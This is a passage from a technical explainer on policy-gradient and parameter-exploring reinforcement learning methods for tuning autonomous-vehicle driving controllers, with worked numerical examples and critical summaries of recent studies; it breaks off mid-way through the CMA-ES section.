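# Policy gradients and exploration for driving controllers, and the risks of exploring on real roads

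## What does it mean to propose and score an update to a driving controller?

A driving controller is the program in an automated vehicle that maps what the car senses to a steering angle, a speed or a planned path. Machine-learning researchers call it a policy and write it π. Its driving depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, usually written θ. Engineers have traditionally chosen these numbers by hand. Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, automates the choice through trial and error. An algorithm proposes a change to θ, tries the changed controller in many traffic situations, scores the drives and keeps changes that improve the score. Policy-gradient methods are one way to propose a change. They use trial drives to estimate which direction to change θ to raise the score.

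*Control Strategies for Autonomous Vehicles* (Samak and Kandhasamy, 2020) describes a layout in which a perception system works out what surrounds the car, a planning system picks a path and a speed, and a control system moves the steering, throttle and brake to follow the plan. A driving controller can be the control system alone, planning and control together, or a single network that turns camera images into a path.

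### From one gain to millions of weights

The simplest steering rule that works tolerably is proportional: the command equals a constant, called the gain, times the error. Take a lane keeper whose only input is its lateral offset y, the distance in metres by which the car sits to the right of the lane centre, and whose only parameter is a gain of θ = −0.4. Its whole program is

u = θ · y

where u is the steering command and negative values mean left. At 0.5 m to the right of the centre the command is −0.4 × 0.5 = −0.2, back to the left. At 0.5 m to the left, y is −0.5 and the command is +0.2, back to the right. A gain too close to zero brings the car back slowly; one that is too large throws it past the centre to the other side. A parameter update for this controller is nothing more than a new value of θ, say −0.5.

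The simplest real controllers are only slightly more complex than this. In *Learning to Tune Pure Pursuit in Autonomous Racing*, Elgouhary and El-Wakeel (2026) kept a classical steering law that aims the car at a point further along the track, and used learning to set how far ahead that point lies (0.35 to 4 m on their small racing car) and a steering gain (0.45 to 1.15). A small network picks both values at every step from the car's speed and the curvature of the track ahead. Strictly, θ here is the network's weights, but they affect the car only through these two values.

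At the other end, the controller is itself a neural network. In *DriveMLP*, Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) trained planners with between 112,000 and 8.7 million weights, and the planners' scores stopped improving at about 2.3 million. The largest rival in their comparison has 14.27 million. An update can also change only some of the weights. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) took the model of openpilot, an open-source lane-keeping system, froze the part that processes images and retrained the remaining 5% of the parameters.

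### How a drive becomes a number

A learner needs a score to compare two values of θ, and defining that score requires a few terms. The state s is everything that matters for driving at one moment. In Canevaro and colleagues' work, it consists of the lane geometry, traffic lights, route, static obstacles, the positions and speeds of other road users, and the car's own speed, acceleration, steering angle and rate of turn. The action a is what the controller does in that state, which in their work is one steering command and one acceleration command. For the one-gain lane keeper, the state is y and the action is u.

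A scenario is a traffic situation defined by a road, a starting state, other road users and an end condition. Canevaro and colleagues cut about 270,000 scenarios, each 15 seconds long, from recordings of human driving in four cities. A rollout, written τ, is one drive of the controller through one scenario. At each step t of the rollout, the learner receives a reward r, a number that rates that step.

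Designers choose the reward, and their choices differ a good deal. Elgouhary and El-Wakeel add points for speed and for passing waypoints and subtract them for jumpy changes of the lookahead distance, for crawling and, most heavily, for collisions. Canevaro and colleagues instead reward closeness to what the recorded human did:

r = 0.7 · exp(−δ / 3κ) + 0.3 · exp(−Δv / 4)

Here δ is the distance between the car and the human's position at that moment, κ is the distance the human moved in that step, and Δv is the difference in speed in metres per second. A perfect match gives a reward of 1. When δ equals κ, the car still gets about 72% of the position term. The rollout ends with a penalty of −1 if the car leaves the drivable area, hits something or differs too much from the recorded speed.

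The return G is the sum of the rewards over the rollout, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards:

G(τ) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Canevaro and colleagues trained with a discount factor of γ = 0.7 and one decision per second, so a reward ten seconds ahead counts less than 3% as much as an immediate one. They put the effective planning horizon at about 3.3 seconds.

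One return says little about a controller, because another scenario, or the same one with a different cyclist, would have produced another return. The quantity to maximise is therefore the expected return over a distribution D of scenarios:

J(θ) = E[G(τ)], with the scenario drawn from D and the controller π with parameters θ driving.

*A Survey on Policy Search for Robotics* (Deisenroth, Neumann and Peters, 2013) gives the probability of a rollout as the probability of its starting state, multiplied at every step by the probability that the controller picks the action it did and the probability that the world then moves to the state that followed. Only the controller's action probabilities depend on θ. The learner can change how the car reacts to a braking lorry, but not how lorries brake. It usually has no formula for how they brake either, so it estimates J from a finite number of rollouts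 instead of computing it exactly.

### The four-step loop

With these definitions, improvement by trial and error comes down to a loop:

1. Propose a parameter update, for instance from θ = −0.4 to θ = −0.6.
2. Drive the candidate through a set of scenarios.
3. Score each rollout by its return and average the returns, as an estimate of J.
4. Keep the candidate if it beats the current controller, otherwise drop it, and start again.

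A toy calculation shows why the second step needs more than one scenario. Suppose each unit of steering command shifts the car sideways by one metre per time step on a slow road and by three metres on a fast road. The car starts 0.5 m to the right of centre, the reward at each time step is minus the square of the offset, and the rollout covers three time steps without discounting.

| Gain θ | Offsets on the slow road (m) | Return | Offsets on the fast road (m) | Return | Average |
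|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.18 | −0.37 | 0.5, −0.1, 0.02 | −0.26 | −0.32 |
| −0.6 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.08 | −0.30 | 0.5, −0.4, 0.32 | −0.51 | −0.40 |

The learner would accept the stronger gain if it tested only on the slow road. But on the fast road that gain makes the car swing from one side of the lane to the other, so the learner rejects it based on the average score over both roads. Samak and Kandhasamy warn that engineers have to tune this family of steering controllers for a particular range of speeds, outside which the controllers become either sluggish or too reactive.

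In practice, the fourth step is often looser than "keep or reject". Elgouhary and El-Wakeel used PPO (proximal policy optimization), a policy-gradient method that discourages large changes to the controller in a single update. Their program drives 4,096 steps in a simulator, updates the controller from that batch, and repeats for up to 1.2 million steps, or about 290 rounds. No update has to pass a test before the next round begins, but every 5,000 steps the program runs the current controller in a separate evaluation environment and saves the best version so far. A run takes a few hours on a desktop computer.

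Companies organise the same work on a much larger scale. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three components of the company's robotaxi system: a Driver, a Simulator that trains and tests it, and a Critic that evaluates its driving and identifies where it should improve. The Simulator has to run in closed loop, meaning that the Driver's actions determine what it encounters next. Waymo (2026) calls simply replaying recorded traffic insufficient because the other cars in a recording don't respond to the Driver.

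### Why not copy human drivers?

A controller can instead learn from the many existing recordings of human driving. Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, adjusts θ until the controller's output matches the human's action in each recorded state. It needs no reward and no trial drives. However, the recordings contain only states that human drivers reached, and a careful human is seldom 1.5 m off the lane centre. When a cloned controller makes a small error, it enters a state slightly outside its training data, where its next error is likely to be larger.

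Canevaro and colleagues cite a known result that, over a drive of T steps, the clone can fall short of the human by as much as 2T²ε, where ε is the average error per step, measured on the human's states. The bound grows with the square of T because one early mistake can spoil all the steps that follow it. If training covers the states that the controller itself reaches, the bound grows only in proportion to T, so doubling the length of a drive doubles the worst case instead of quadrupling it. Driving on ordinary roads often goes better than these worst cases. Gao and colleagues note that on straight roads most models drift and then steer back.

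Junctions leave less room for error. Gao and colleagues tested six published driving models on turns in simulators they describe as photorealistic. When one model planned from positions on a human's recorded drive, its path left a 1 m corridor around the human's line in 2–3% of the frames inside junctions. When it planned from positions it had reached by driving itself, its path left the corridor in 12% of those frames. Four of the models succeed on 86–95% of turns in NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores plans made at or near positions the human reached. When the same four drove themselves in the simulators, they completed between 9% and 68% of turns, depending on the model and the simulator, even though the rule for success was more lenient.

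As a remedy, Gao and colleagues tried DAgger (dataset aggregation), in which the controller drives and a teacher supplies the right action for the states it reaches. Openpilot's model passed 19% of turns in one simulator before any retraining, 51% after further training on logs and 76% after the closed-loop stage. Only part of the last rise came from the controller's own states. Without the samples labelled from those states, the pass rate was 9 points lower in that simulator and 14 and 15 points lower in two others.

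DAgger still needs a person or program to supply the correct action. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) identifies the cost of this labelling as the limit on DAgger's scale, and notes that reinforcement learning removes the expert but relies on handcrafted rewards instead. A controller trained by trial and error learns the consequences of its mistakes because it keeps driving after making them, but it optimises whatever the reward happens to measure.

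The reward that Canevaro and colleagues built from human recordings is a compromise between the two. They trained the same network with behaviour cloning and with closed-loop PPO, which allows a fairly clean comparison. On a standard set of simulated city scenarios in which the other cars react, the network scored 32.36 after cloning and 86.51 after PPO. The gap was 53 to 55 points at every network size they tried. Plain cloning is a weak baseline, though. The best imitation-based planner in their comparison, which has a more elaborate design and six times as many weights, scored 83.31, only about 3 points below the PPO-trained network. Closed-loop training also took nearly five times as much computation as cloning the same network.

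### Why the learner has to explore

An imitation learner doesn't need to know what other actions would have done, because each recorded state comes with the action the human took. A trial-and-error learner has only scores for the actions it tried. Suppose the lane keeper drives for a year with θ fixed at −0.4. Every time it is 0.5 m to the right, it issues a command of −0.2. The log then contains ample evidence about the effects of −0.2 at that offset but none about −0.1 or −0.3, so no analysis of the log alone can determine whether a stronger gain would be better. Deisenroth and colleagues state the general requirement that rollouts must vary, because otherwise there is nothing from which to determine an update.

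Exploration deliberately supplies that variation by trying actions or parameters that the current controller does not rate best. The one alternative is to calculate the effect of a changed θ without driving, which requires an accurate mathematical model of the car and the traffic. But somebody has to obtain that model, and a model learned from driving data will be unreliable for actions missing from the data.

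The learner can vary either the action or the parameter. If it adds noise to the action, the lane keeper at 0.5 m sometimes issues −0.15 and sometimes −0.25 where its rule gives −0.2. If it perturbs the parameter instead, it might drive a whole rollout at θ = −0.45, which gives −0.225 at that offset and keeps the driving style consistent throughout. Most policy-gradient methods add the noise to the action. The network of Canevaro and colleagues, for example, outputs a mean and a variance for steering and for acceleration, and the program draws the command from that distribution. Elgouhary and El-Wakeel add a small bonus to the training objective for keeping the distribution wide, because a controller that settles too early on one behavior stops producing the comparisons it learns from.

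Varied practice also seems to make a controller somewhat more robust. When Canevaro and colleagues disturbed the steering and acceleration commands at test time, their controller still scored above 82, while a leading imitation-based planner fell to nearly 40 under the same noise. Half of that planner's training samples had included artificial disturbances.

How much to explore is a matter of judgement. Deisenroth and colleagues report that many algorithms reduce exploration too quickly and stop improving, while too much exploration, especially with new noise at every step, makes the commands jump and can damage the robot. Most methods therefore try only small changes to the current controller. On a public road, even a small change affects how a real car steers near other people.

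## How does a policy gradient turn trial drives into an update?

A policy-gradient method lets the controller drive with slightly random actions, records the returns, and makes the actions that preceded good returns more probable. The lane keeper with a single gain is enough to show the calculation.

### From random actions to a slope

Suppose the lane keeper draws its steering command u from a normal distribution with mean θ · y and standard deviation σ = 0.1, instead of always issuing θ · y. With θ = −0.4 and the car 0.5 m to the right of the lane centre, the mean command is −0.2, and about two thirds of the commands fall between −0.3 and −0.1. The controller now assigns a probability π(a | s) to each action a in each state s.

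Random commands let the controller explore, and they also give the expected return J(θ) a usable gradient. A car either clips the kerb or misses it, so without randomness a tiny change in θ can make the return of a drive jump. With random commands, the same change only makes bad commands slightly more or less likely, so J(θ) changes gradually.

To find the slope, write J as a sum over all possible rollouts τ, each with its probability P and its return G:

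J(θ) = Σ P(τ; θ) · G(τ)

Only P depends on θ, so the slope is ∇J(θ) = Σ ∇P(τ; θ) · G(τ), where ∇ stands for the derivative with respect to each parameter. In this form it isn't an average over drives, so nobody can estimate it by driving and averaging. The log-derivative trick repairs that. The derivative of log P is ∇P / P, hence ∇P = P · ∇log P, and

∇J(θ) = Σ P(τ; θ) · ∇log P(τ; θ) · G(τ) = E[G(τ) · ∇log P(τ; θ)]

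The slope is now an expected value, which a batch of actual rollouts can estimate.

P still seems to call for a model of the traffic. But of the probabilities multiplied together in P, only those of the controller's actions depend on θ. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and all the other terms have a derivative of zero:

∇J(θ) = E[G(τ) · Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ)]

How lorries brake still affects which rollouts occur and what they return, but the learner never has to know the probabilities.

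Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, named this family of rules REINFORCE. He proved that, with one step size for all parameters, the average update equals the step size times the true slope. Such an estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average, though any single one may be far off.

For the lane keeper's bell curve, ∇log π is (u − θy) · y / σ². A command of −0.3 gives (−0.1 × 0.5) / 0.01 = −5, so lowering θ makes this command more probable. A command of −0.1 gives +5. If one drive with −0.3 returned 8 and another with −0.1 returned 4, multiplying each gradient by its return gives −40 and +20, which average −10. A step size of 0.001 then moves θ from −0.40 to −0.41, a slightly stronger pull towards the lane centre.

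### Crediting each action separately

REINFORCE multiplies every action in a drive by the return of the whole drive, including rewards that came before the action. In 1999, Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved a result, the policy gradient theorem, in which each action has its own multiplier:

∇J(θ) = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(a | s) · Q(s, a)

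Here d(s) measures how often the current controller reaches state s, with later visits discounted, and Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in s and then following the current controller.

The policy gradient theorem has no term for how a new θ changes which states the car reaches, even though a stronger gain, for instance, may make an offset of 0.5 m rarer. The proof starts from the value of a state, V(s), which is the average of Q(s, a) over the controller's actions. The slope of V(s) has one part from the changed action probabilities in s and one part from the changed value of the next state. That second part splits in the same way at the next state, and so on through the drive. This leaves only terms about action probabilities, one for each state the car may reach, so the learner can estimate the slope from the states it meets while driving with the current θ.

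### Why subtracting a baseline helps

With a baseline b, the learner multiplies ∇log π by the return minus b instead of by the return. For the two drives above, suppose earlier drives from the same offset returned 6 on average:

| Command u | Return | ∇log π | Contribution without a baseline | Contribution with b = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 8 | −5 | −40 | −10 |
| −0.1 | 4 | +5 | +20 | −10 |
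| Average | 6 | 0 | −10 | −10 |

The average is −10 with or without the baseline, but with the baseline, each drive alone would move θ in the right direction. Without it, an update from the second drive alone would have moved θ to −0.38, weakening the gain.

The effect grows with the size of the returns. If both drives earn a bonus of 100 for finishing the route, their contributions without a baseline become −540 and +520. The average is still −10, but an update from a single drive would move θ to either −0.94 or +0.12, and a positive gain steers the car away from the lane centre. With a baseline of 106, each drive again contributes −10.

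Subtracting b adds no bias because the probabilities of all actions sum to 1. The average of b · ∇log π over the controller's actions is b · Σ π · (∇π / π) = b · ∇(Σ π) = b · ∇1 = 0. For this derivation to hold, b can't depend on the action taken, but it can depend on the state. This is useful because a return of 6 may be poor on an empty road and excellent at a blocked junction.

Williams wrote that his theory gave no basis for choosing one baseline over another, but his experiments convinced him that an adaptive baseline could greatly speed up learning. Sutton and colleagues recommend using the best available estimate of V(s) as the baseline. The multiplier is then an estimate of the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which is how much better the action turned out than the controller's average in that state.

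### The critic

V(s) is unknown, so most current methods train a second model, called the critic, to predict it. The controller is then called the actor. With the critic, the method can judge an action before the drive is over. For example, the critic might predict 6 for the current state, and a command might earn a reward of 1 and lead to a state where the critic predicts 7. With a discount factor of 0.9, the estimated advantage is then 1 + 0.9 × 7 − 6 = 1.3.

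This one-step estimate is much less noisy than the full return, but it includes any error in the critic, which the full return does not. A common compromise, generalised advantage estimation, takes a weighted sum of the one-step estimates over the rest of the drive. The weights shrink for later steps, at a rate set by a factor λ between 0 and 1.

A poor critic can push the update in the wrong direction. Sutton and colleagues proved that the slope stays exact with a learned critic if the critic has settled on its best fit and has a particular mathematical form matched to the controller. They cite the control theorist John Tsitsiklis, who remarked that critics linear in certain features may be the only ones that qualify. Today's large critic networks generally lack that guarantee. Even where the proof applies, it guarantees only a locally optimal controller, meaning one that no small change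 improves.

A critic that scores actions as well as states also permits a different kind of update. In a deterministic policy gradient the actor issues one fixed command in each state, and the learner asks how the critic's score would change if that command moved a little. The chain rule gives the slope as

∇J(θ) = E[∇θ μ(s) · ∇ₐ Q(s, a)], evaluated at a = μ(s)

where μ(s) is the actor's command. For the lane keeper μ = θ · y, so the first factor is y = 0.5. If the critic has fitted a straight line through the two drives above, its score falls by 20 for each unit of steering to the right, and the slope is 0.5 × (−20) = −10, the same answer as before.

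A deterministic actor does not explore on its own, so the learner adds noise to its commands during training. Sigaud and Stulp (2018), in *Policy Search in Continuous Action Domains*, describe two usual choices: independent bell-curve noise at each step, and correlated noise that drifts from one step to the next. (Other methods perturb θ instead.) DDPG, or deep deterministic policy gradient, combines this scheme with neural networks, and the British company Wayve later used it on a real car. DDPG stores past steps in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it, so one step of driving can be used in many updates. It also keeps a slowly changing copy of the critic to supply the training targets. Without this copy, each update to the critic would also shift its targets, and its estimates could diverge.

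### Limiting the size of an update

A slope is reliable only near the θ that produced the drives. Yet fresh drives are expensive, so it pays to take several gradient steps on each batch. PPO makes that practical by removing the reward for moving too far. Let ρ be the probability of a recorded action under the new controller divided by its probability under the controller that drove. PPO maximises

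L(θ) = E[min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)]

where clip replaces any value outside the range with the nearest limit. Elgouhary and El-Wakeel set ε to 0.2, so the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2.

The command −0.3 has an advantage of 2. When θ moves from −0.40 to −0.41, the command becomes 1.05 times as likely and its term in L rises from 2.00 to 2.10. At θ = −0.50, the command would be about 1.45 times as likely as at −0.40 and the term would be 2.91, but clipping holds it at 1.2 × 2 = 2.40. From about θ = −0.44 onwards the term is flat, so this drive stops contributing to the gradient. If an update has instead made a bad action more probable, the minimum in PPO's formula keeps the full, unclipped penalty, so the next gradient step can make that action less probable again.

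Clipping does not strictly limit how far the policy can move, because other samples in the batch can keep pushing the same weights after one sample stops contributing a gradient. Many programs therefore also track the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. For two bell curves of equal spread, it is the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ². At an offset of 0.5 m, moving θ from −0.40 to −0.44 gives a divergence of 0.02, and moving it to −0.50 gives 0.125. Elgouhary and El-Wakeel monitor the divergence against a target of 0.015.

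Designers can measure the divergence from different reference points. Sigaud and Stulp describe TRPO, a 2015 algorithm that bounds the divergence between one controller and the next. Many small steps, each within the bound, can still add up to a large change from the original controller. When the original controller already drives tolerably because it learned from humans, designers often subtract a KL penalty at every update, which is a constant times the divergence from that controller.

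### Comparing several drives of the same scenario

Group-relative advantages do not need a critic. The learner runs several rollouts of the same scenario, subtracts the group's average return from each rollout's return and usually divides by the group's standard deviation. If four drives through one junction have returns of 8, 4, 7 and 5, the average is 6, the standard deviation is 1.58 and the advantages are 1.26, −1.26, 0.63 and −0.63. Researchers developed the method for language models that solve mathematics problems, where sampling several answers to one question is easy.

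Subtracting the group's average return keeps a hard scenario from counting against the controller, because every drive in the group faced the same difficulty. However, each return is part of the average subtracted from it, so the baseline depends on the action, which it should not. With N independent drives, this shrinks the average slope to (N − 1)/N of its true size, a loss of half with two drives and an eighth with eight, but leaves its direction unchanged. Dividing by the standard deviation is less harmless, because it gives a scenario where all the drives were nearly alike as much weight as one where some crashed.

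If every drive in a group gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. In the basic form, every action in a drive also gets the same advantage, whether the action was good or bad. The method needs many drives that begin from the same starting state, which is possible in a simulator but not on a public road.

### Tuning two numbers of a racing controller

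The lookahead study by Elgouhary and El-Wakeel is a simple example of PPO because the learner controls only two numbers, the lookahead distance L and the gain g. A classical tracker then steers by g · 2y′ / L², where y′ is the sideways distance to a target point on the racing line. The network reads the curvature at three points up to about 4 m ahead and chooses L and g. A filter moves both only a fifth of the way towards each new choice, which softens the random jumps. PPO makes five passes over each batch of 4,096 steps in portions of 256, or up to 80 gradient steps per batch.

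One of the heaviest terms in the reward penalises lookahead distances that stray from a hand-written rule, which lengthens the lookahead distance L with speed and shortens it before bends. The trained network also shortens L in bends, so part of that behaviour was built into the reward from the start. The reward has no similar term for the gain.

Training used a simulated copy of the Hockenheim circuit, and the tests used two circuits the learner had never driven. Each controller ran at the fastest speed setting at which it finished all ten laps. On the Yas Marina layout, the learned pair averaged 45.10 seconds a lap. A network that learned only the lookahead took 46.04 seconds, a simple rule that lengthens the lookahead with speed took 46.41, and a fixed lookahead took 52.97. The controllers ranked in the same order on the Montreal layout, but the reported average for the learned pair, 32.85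 seconds, is too high to be consistent with its reported fastest and slowest laps.

The network then drove a real one-tenth-scale car without retraining. All controllers followed the same speed profile, capped at 6 m/s. The learned pair averaged 9.46 seconds a lap, against 9.72 for the speed-based rule and 9.85 for the fixed lookahead. Its 0.26-second lead over the speed-based rule is about one standard deviation of either controller's lap times (0.23 to 0.27 seconds). The network clearly worked on hardware, but its advantage there was slight. Its task was also easier than a road car's, because it had an accurate map, a racing line computed in advance, no traffic, and a classical steering law between the network and the wheels.

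### Adjusting one percent of a large planner

*AXE* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry to a driving challenge in AlpaSim, an NVIDIA simulator that renders camera images from reconstructions of real drives. The planner, built at the South Korean university KAIST, ranks 8,192 fixed candidate paths, each four seconds long, and picks one. It had first learned from recorded human driving and from simulator-generated scores for the candidates.

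For the reinforcement-learning stage, the team froze all 48.3 million weights of this planner and added 0.54 million new ones with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA adds a trainable correction to each large weight matrix, formed by multiplying two much narrower matrices. The critic has 1.78 million weights, more than three times as many as PPO could change in the planner.

Several safeguards keep the tuned planner near the original. PPO clips at 0.1 instead of 0.2, an update stops early if the approximate KL divergence exceeds 0.045, and a KL penalty with a weight of 0.02 discourages the planner from diverging from its state before this stage. The fixed set of paths also limits exploration, because PPO can change which path the planner chooses but can't add one that the set lacks, such as a tight U-turn.

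During training the planner made two decisions a second, although the simulator runs at ten steps a second. Deciding less often saves image rendering and leaves fewer decisions to divide the credit among. Each batch held about 2,048 decisions from 48 parallel simulations. The whole run covered 30,894 drives and 460 updates in about 34.5 hours on eight H100 processors. Calculated from the reported totals, an average drive in the first and longer stage had about 30 decisions, or 15 seconds. For the last five hours the team used only the 894 scenes in which the planner sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, because those offer the most to learn from.

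We don't know how much PPO improved the planner, because Lim and colleagues don't report scores from before and after this stage. They list 1,761 training scenes and 441 validation scenes, but the first stage drove 2,202 scenes, exactly the sum of the two. If the learner trained on the validation scenes, a good result on them would be weak evidence that it can handle new ones. AXE is therefore evidence that one can run PPO on a large camera-based planner in a day and a half, but not that PPO improves the planner's driving.

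### Scoring every action instead of sampling

If a program can score every available action, the learner doesn't have to sample actions. *ZTRS* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to train a camera-based planner from rewards alone. Earlier planners that learned only from rewards, such as CaRL, used object lists and maps instead of images. ZTRS chooses among 16,384 fixed four-second paths. For each moment in a set of recorded drives, a rule-based program scores every path for collisions, leaving the drivable area, progress, comfort and similar criteria. Because the paths never change, the scores can be stored and reused throughout training.

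The update is the inner sum of the policy gradient theorem, with the score in place of Q:

∇J(θ) = E[Σₐ A(s, a) · ∇π(a | s)]

REINFORCE estimates this sum from a single sampled action. ZTRS computes the full sum, so the only remaining sampling noise comes from the choice of recorded moments. Li and colleagues subtract a penalty from a path's score when it conflicts with the path chosen a moment earlier, then rescale the scores to an average of zero.

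In their ablation on a standard set of recorded city scenes, the exhaustive update scored 85.3, while the usual update from a single sampled path, with the same reward, scored 75.0. Training the planner to copy only the best-scoring path scored 76.7, because many different paths can score well and a single target leaves the others out. Copying human drivers scored 86.2, so training with rewards had not yet outperformed imitation on ordinary scenes.

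ZTRS scored 45.5 on a harder set with synthetic follow-up scenes, compared with 45.3 for the best imitation-based rival. In a closed-loop simulator, it completed 42.6% of the route on average, compared with 38.0% for the same rival, but their overall driving scores were almost equal at 28.9 and 28.6. Some of this performance does not come from the policy gradient, because ZTRS also uses separate predictions of the rule-based scores to choose the final path.

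The method avoids exploration by treating each decision as a separate task that ends once the learner has chosen a path and received a score. Training therefore doesn't penalize a path that scores well over four seconds but leaves the car in the wrong lane for the next turn. The method also depends on a program that can score paths nobody drove, which requires predicting what other road users would have done.

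### Where the estimates fail

Longer drives make the estimate noisier. In the lane keeper example, ∇log π has a typical size of 5 for each command. A 20-second drive with ten commands a second has 200 of these random terms, and if the offset stayed near 0.5 m, their sum would have a typical size of 5 × √200, or about 71. Plain REINFORCE multiplies the whole sum by a single return. If the car swerves into a bollard at second 18, the steering at second 2 gets as much blame as the swerve. Williams found this version especially slow and attributed this to its spreading credit or blame evenly over all past steps.

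The usual remedies are the critic and the discount factor, which both reduce the direct influence of later rewards on an update. Lim and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.951 per half-second and λ = 0.774. A reward ten seconds away keeps about 37% of its weight in the return, but the weight of the critic's one-step estimates halves about every 1.1 seconds. Anything later can affect the actor only through the critic's predictions, so a mistake that takes ten seconds to cause trouble goes uncorrected unless the critic has learned to predict that trouble.

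Exploration can also stop before the controller performs well. Many controllers learn the spread σ along with the mean. In Williams's analysis, a better-than-expected action within one standard deviation of the mean narrows the spread, and one further out widens it. This is useful near a local maximum of expected return. But if all returns are positive and there is no baseline, every trial makes the action just taken more probable, even a poor one. About two thirds of the trials fall within one standard deviation of the mean, so most trials narrow the spread. Williams reports simulations in which the spread shrank to zero before the mean had reached any local maximum, which left the learner with no different actions to compare.

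A baseline reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Williams notes that for a simple learner with two actions, the average update always favours the better action, but the learner can still settle permanently on the worse one. Designers therefore deliberately keep the learner's choices varied. Williams mentions early experiments that added to the reward the entropy of the choices, a measure of how spread out they are. Elgouhary and El-Wakeel's exploration bonus works on the same principle. Lim and colleagues instead adjust the randomness of the planner's choice to keep its entropy near 2.5 nats, about the same as choosing evenly among 12 paths.

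Keeping the spread small for comfort or safety can make the update noisier. Returns vary for reasons unrelated to the steering, such as a pedestrian who steps out, and the estimator multiplies this variation by a factor of typical size y/σ, which is 5 in the example. Cutting σ from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the random steering variations ten times smaller, but it raises the factor to 50 while the slope stays about the same. Averaging over N drives reduces noise only by a factor of √N, so where this kind of variation dominates, an equally accurate update takes about 100 times as many drives with the smaller σ.

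## When are the controller's parameters perturbed instead of its actions?

Engineers tend to perturb the controller's parameters instead of its actions when drives are long, when there are few parameters, or when the controller contains non-differentiable steps. The learner draws a slightly different parameter vector, holds it fixed for a whole drive without adding noise to the steering, and uses only the total score.

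### Finite differences

The oldest way to turn such scores into an update is to nudge one parameter by δ in both directions and divide the difference in score by the distance between the two settings:

slope ≈ (J(θ + δ) − J(θ − δ)) / 2δ

If θ = −0.4 and δ = 0.1, and the gain −0.5 scores 8 while the gain −0.3 scores 4, the estimate is (4 − 8) / 0.2 = −20. A step size of 0.001 then moves θ to −0.42. The policy gradient for the same lane keeper was −10, which is also negative, so both methods make the gain stronger. The estimates differ in size because the policy gradient used returns that followed a single changed command, while this method uses returns from drives where the gain was changed throughout.

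With d parameters, the learner needs 2d drives for one update, or 506 for a small network of 253 weights. Vemula, Sun and Bagnell (2019), in *Contrasting Exploration in Parameter and Action Space*, analyse a cheaper version that changes all parameters at once. It draws a random direction u of length 1, drives with θ + δu and θ − δu, and updates

θ ← θ + α · d · (J⁺ − J⁻) / 2δ · u

where α is the step size and J⁺ and J⁻ are the two scores. One pair measures the slope only along u. The factor d makes up for what a random direction misses on average, so the estimates from many pairs settle on a slightly smoothed version of the full slope.

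### Parameter-exploring policy gradients

Finite differences require someone to choose δ. *Parameter-exploring policy gradients* (Sehnke, Osendorfer and colleagues, 2010) lets the learner adjust it. Each parameter has its own bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the learner draws θ from these curves before a drive. The log-derivative trick then works as it does for actions, but with the probability of the drawn θ in place of the action probabilities.

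Sehnke (2013), in *Efficient Baseline-free Sampling in Parameter Exploring Policy Gradients*, gives the rule for mirrored pairs. The learner draws a perturbation ε, drives with μ + ε and μ − ε, and gets the returns r⁺ and r⁻:

Δμ = α · ε · (r⁺ − r⁻) / 2

Δσ = α · ((r⁺ + r⁻) / 2 − b) · (ε² − σ²) / σ

Here b is a running average of earlier returns. When a pair's perturbation is larger than σ, the spread grows if the pair's mean return is above b and shrinks if it is below. The first rule is based on the slope estimate ε(r⁺ − r⁻) / 2σ². With ε = σ = 0.1, this gives −20 for the lane keeper, the same value as finite differences.

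The learner compares two mirrored drives, rather than one drive with the average, because crashes skew the average. If nine drives in ten return 8 and the tenth crashes and returns −92, the average is −2. A mediocre drive that returns 5 then looks 7 points better than usual, and the learner moves towards its parameters. In a mirrored pair with returns of 8 and 5, the learner moves towards the parameters that returned 8. The spread σ still depends on b, so Sehnke added a second, approximately mirrored pair to remove that dependence too. This roughly halved the number of samples needed on a mathematical test function with many local optima, but brought no gain on a smooth one.

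### Evolution strategies

Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, applied nearly the same estimator to large networks. They kept σ constant and averaged over many drives at once:

θ ← θ + α · (1 / nσ) · Σ Fᵢ εᵢ

Each εᵢ is a vector of standard normal noise, Fᵢ is the return of a drive with θ + σεᵢ, and n is the number of drives. For the lane keeper with σ = 0.1 and the mirrored pair ε = +1 and −1, the sum is 4 − 8 = −4, and dividing by 2 × 0.1 gives −20 again. Salimans and colleagues replace the returns with their ranks so that one disastrous drive can't dominate the update.

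The method suits large computer clusters. If every machine has the others' random seeds, each can reconstruct every perturbation and has to send only one number per drive, its return. With 1,440 parallel workers, a simulated humanoid learned to walk in under 10 minutes. On most Atari games the method needed 3 to 10 times as much data as a policy-gradient competitor to reach the same score, but it used about a third as much computation per unit of data because it trains no critic and computes no derivatives.

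The (1+1) evolution strategy, a simpler related method, perturbs the current controller's parameters once, tests the result and keeps the better of the two controllers, without estimating a slope.

### CMA-ES

All of these methods draw the noise for each parameter independently, which wastes drives when the best value of one parameter depends on another. In the racing controller of Elgouhary and El-Wakeel, steering is proportional to g / L², so if the lookahead L is 10% longer, the gain g must be about 21% higher to steer equally hard. Good pairs of values therefore lie in a narrow band where g rises with L, and most independent draws fall outside it.

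CMA-ES, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, learns the direction of the ridge. Pourchot and Sigaud (2018), in *CEM-RL*, give the core of the update. The learner draws a population from a bell curve with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, drives each member, and keeps the K best, z₁ to z_K, with weights wᵢ that add up to 1:

μ_new = Σᵢ wᵢ zᵢ

Σ_new = Σᵢ wᵢ (zᵢ − μ_old)(zᵢ − μ_old)ᵀ

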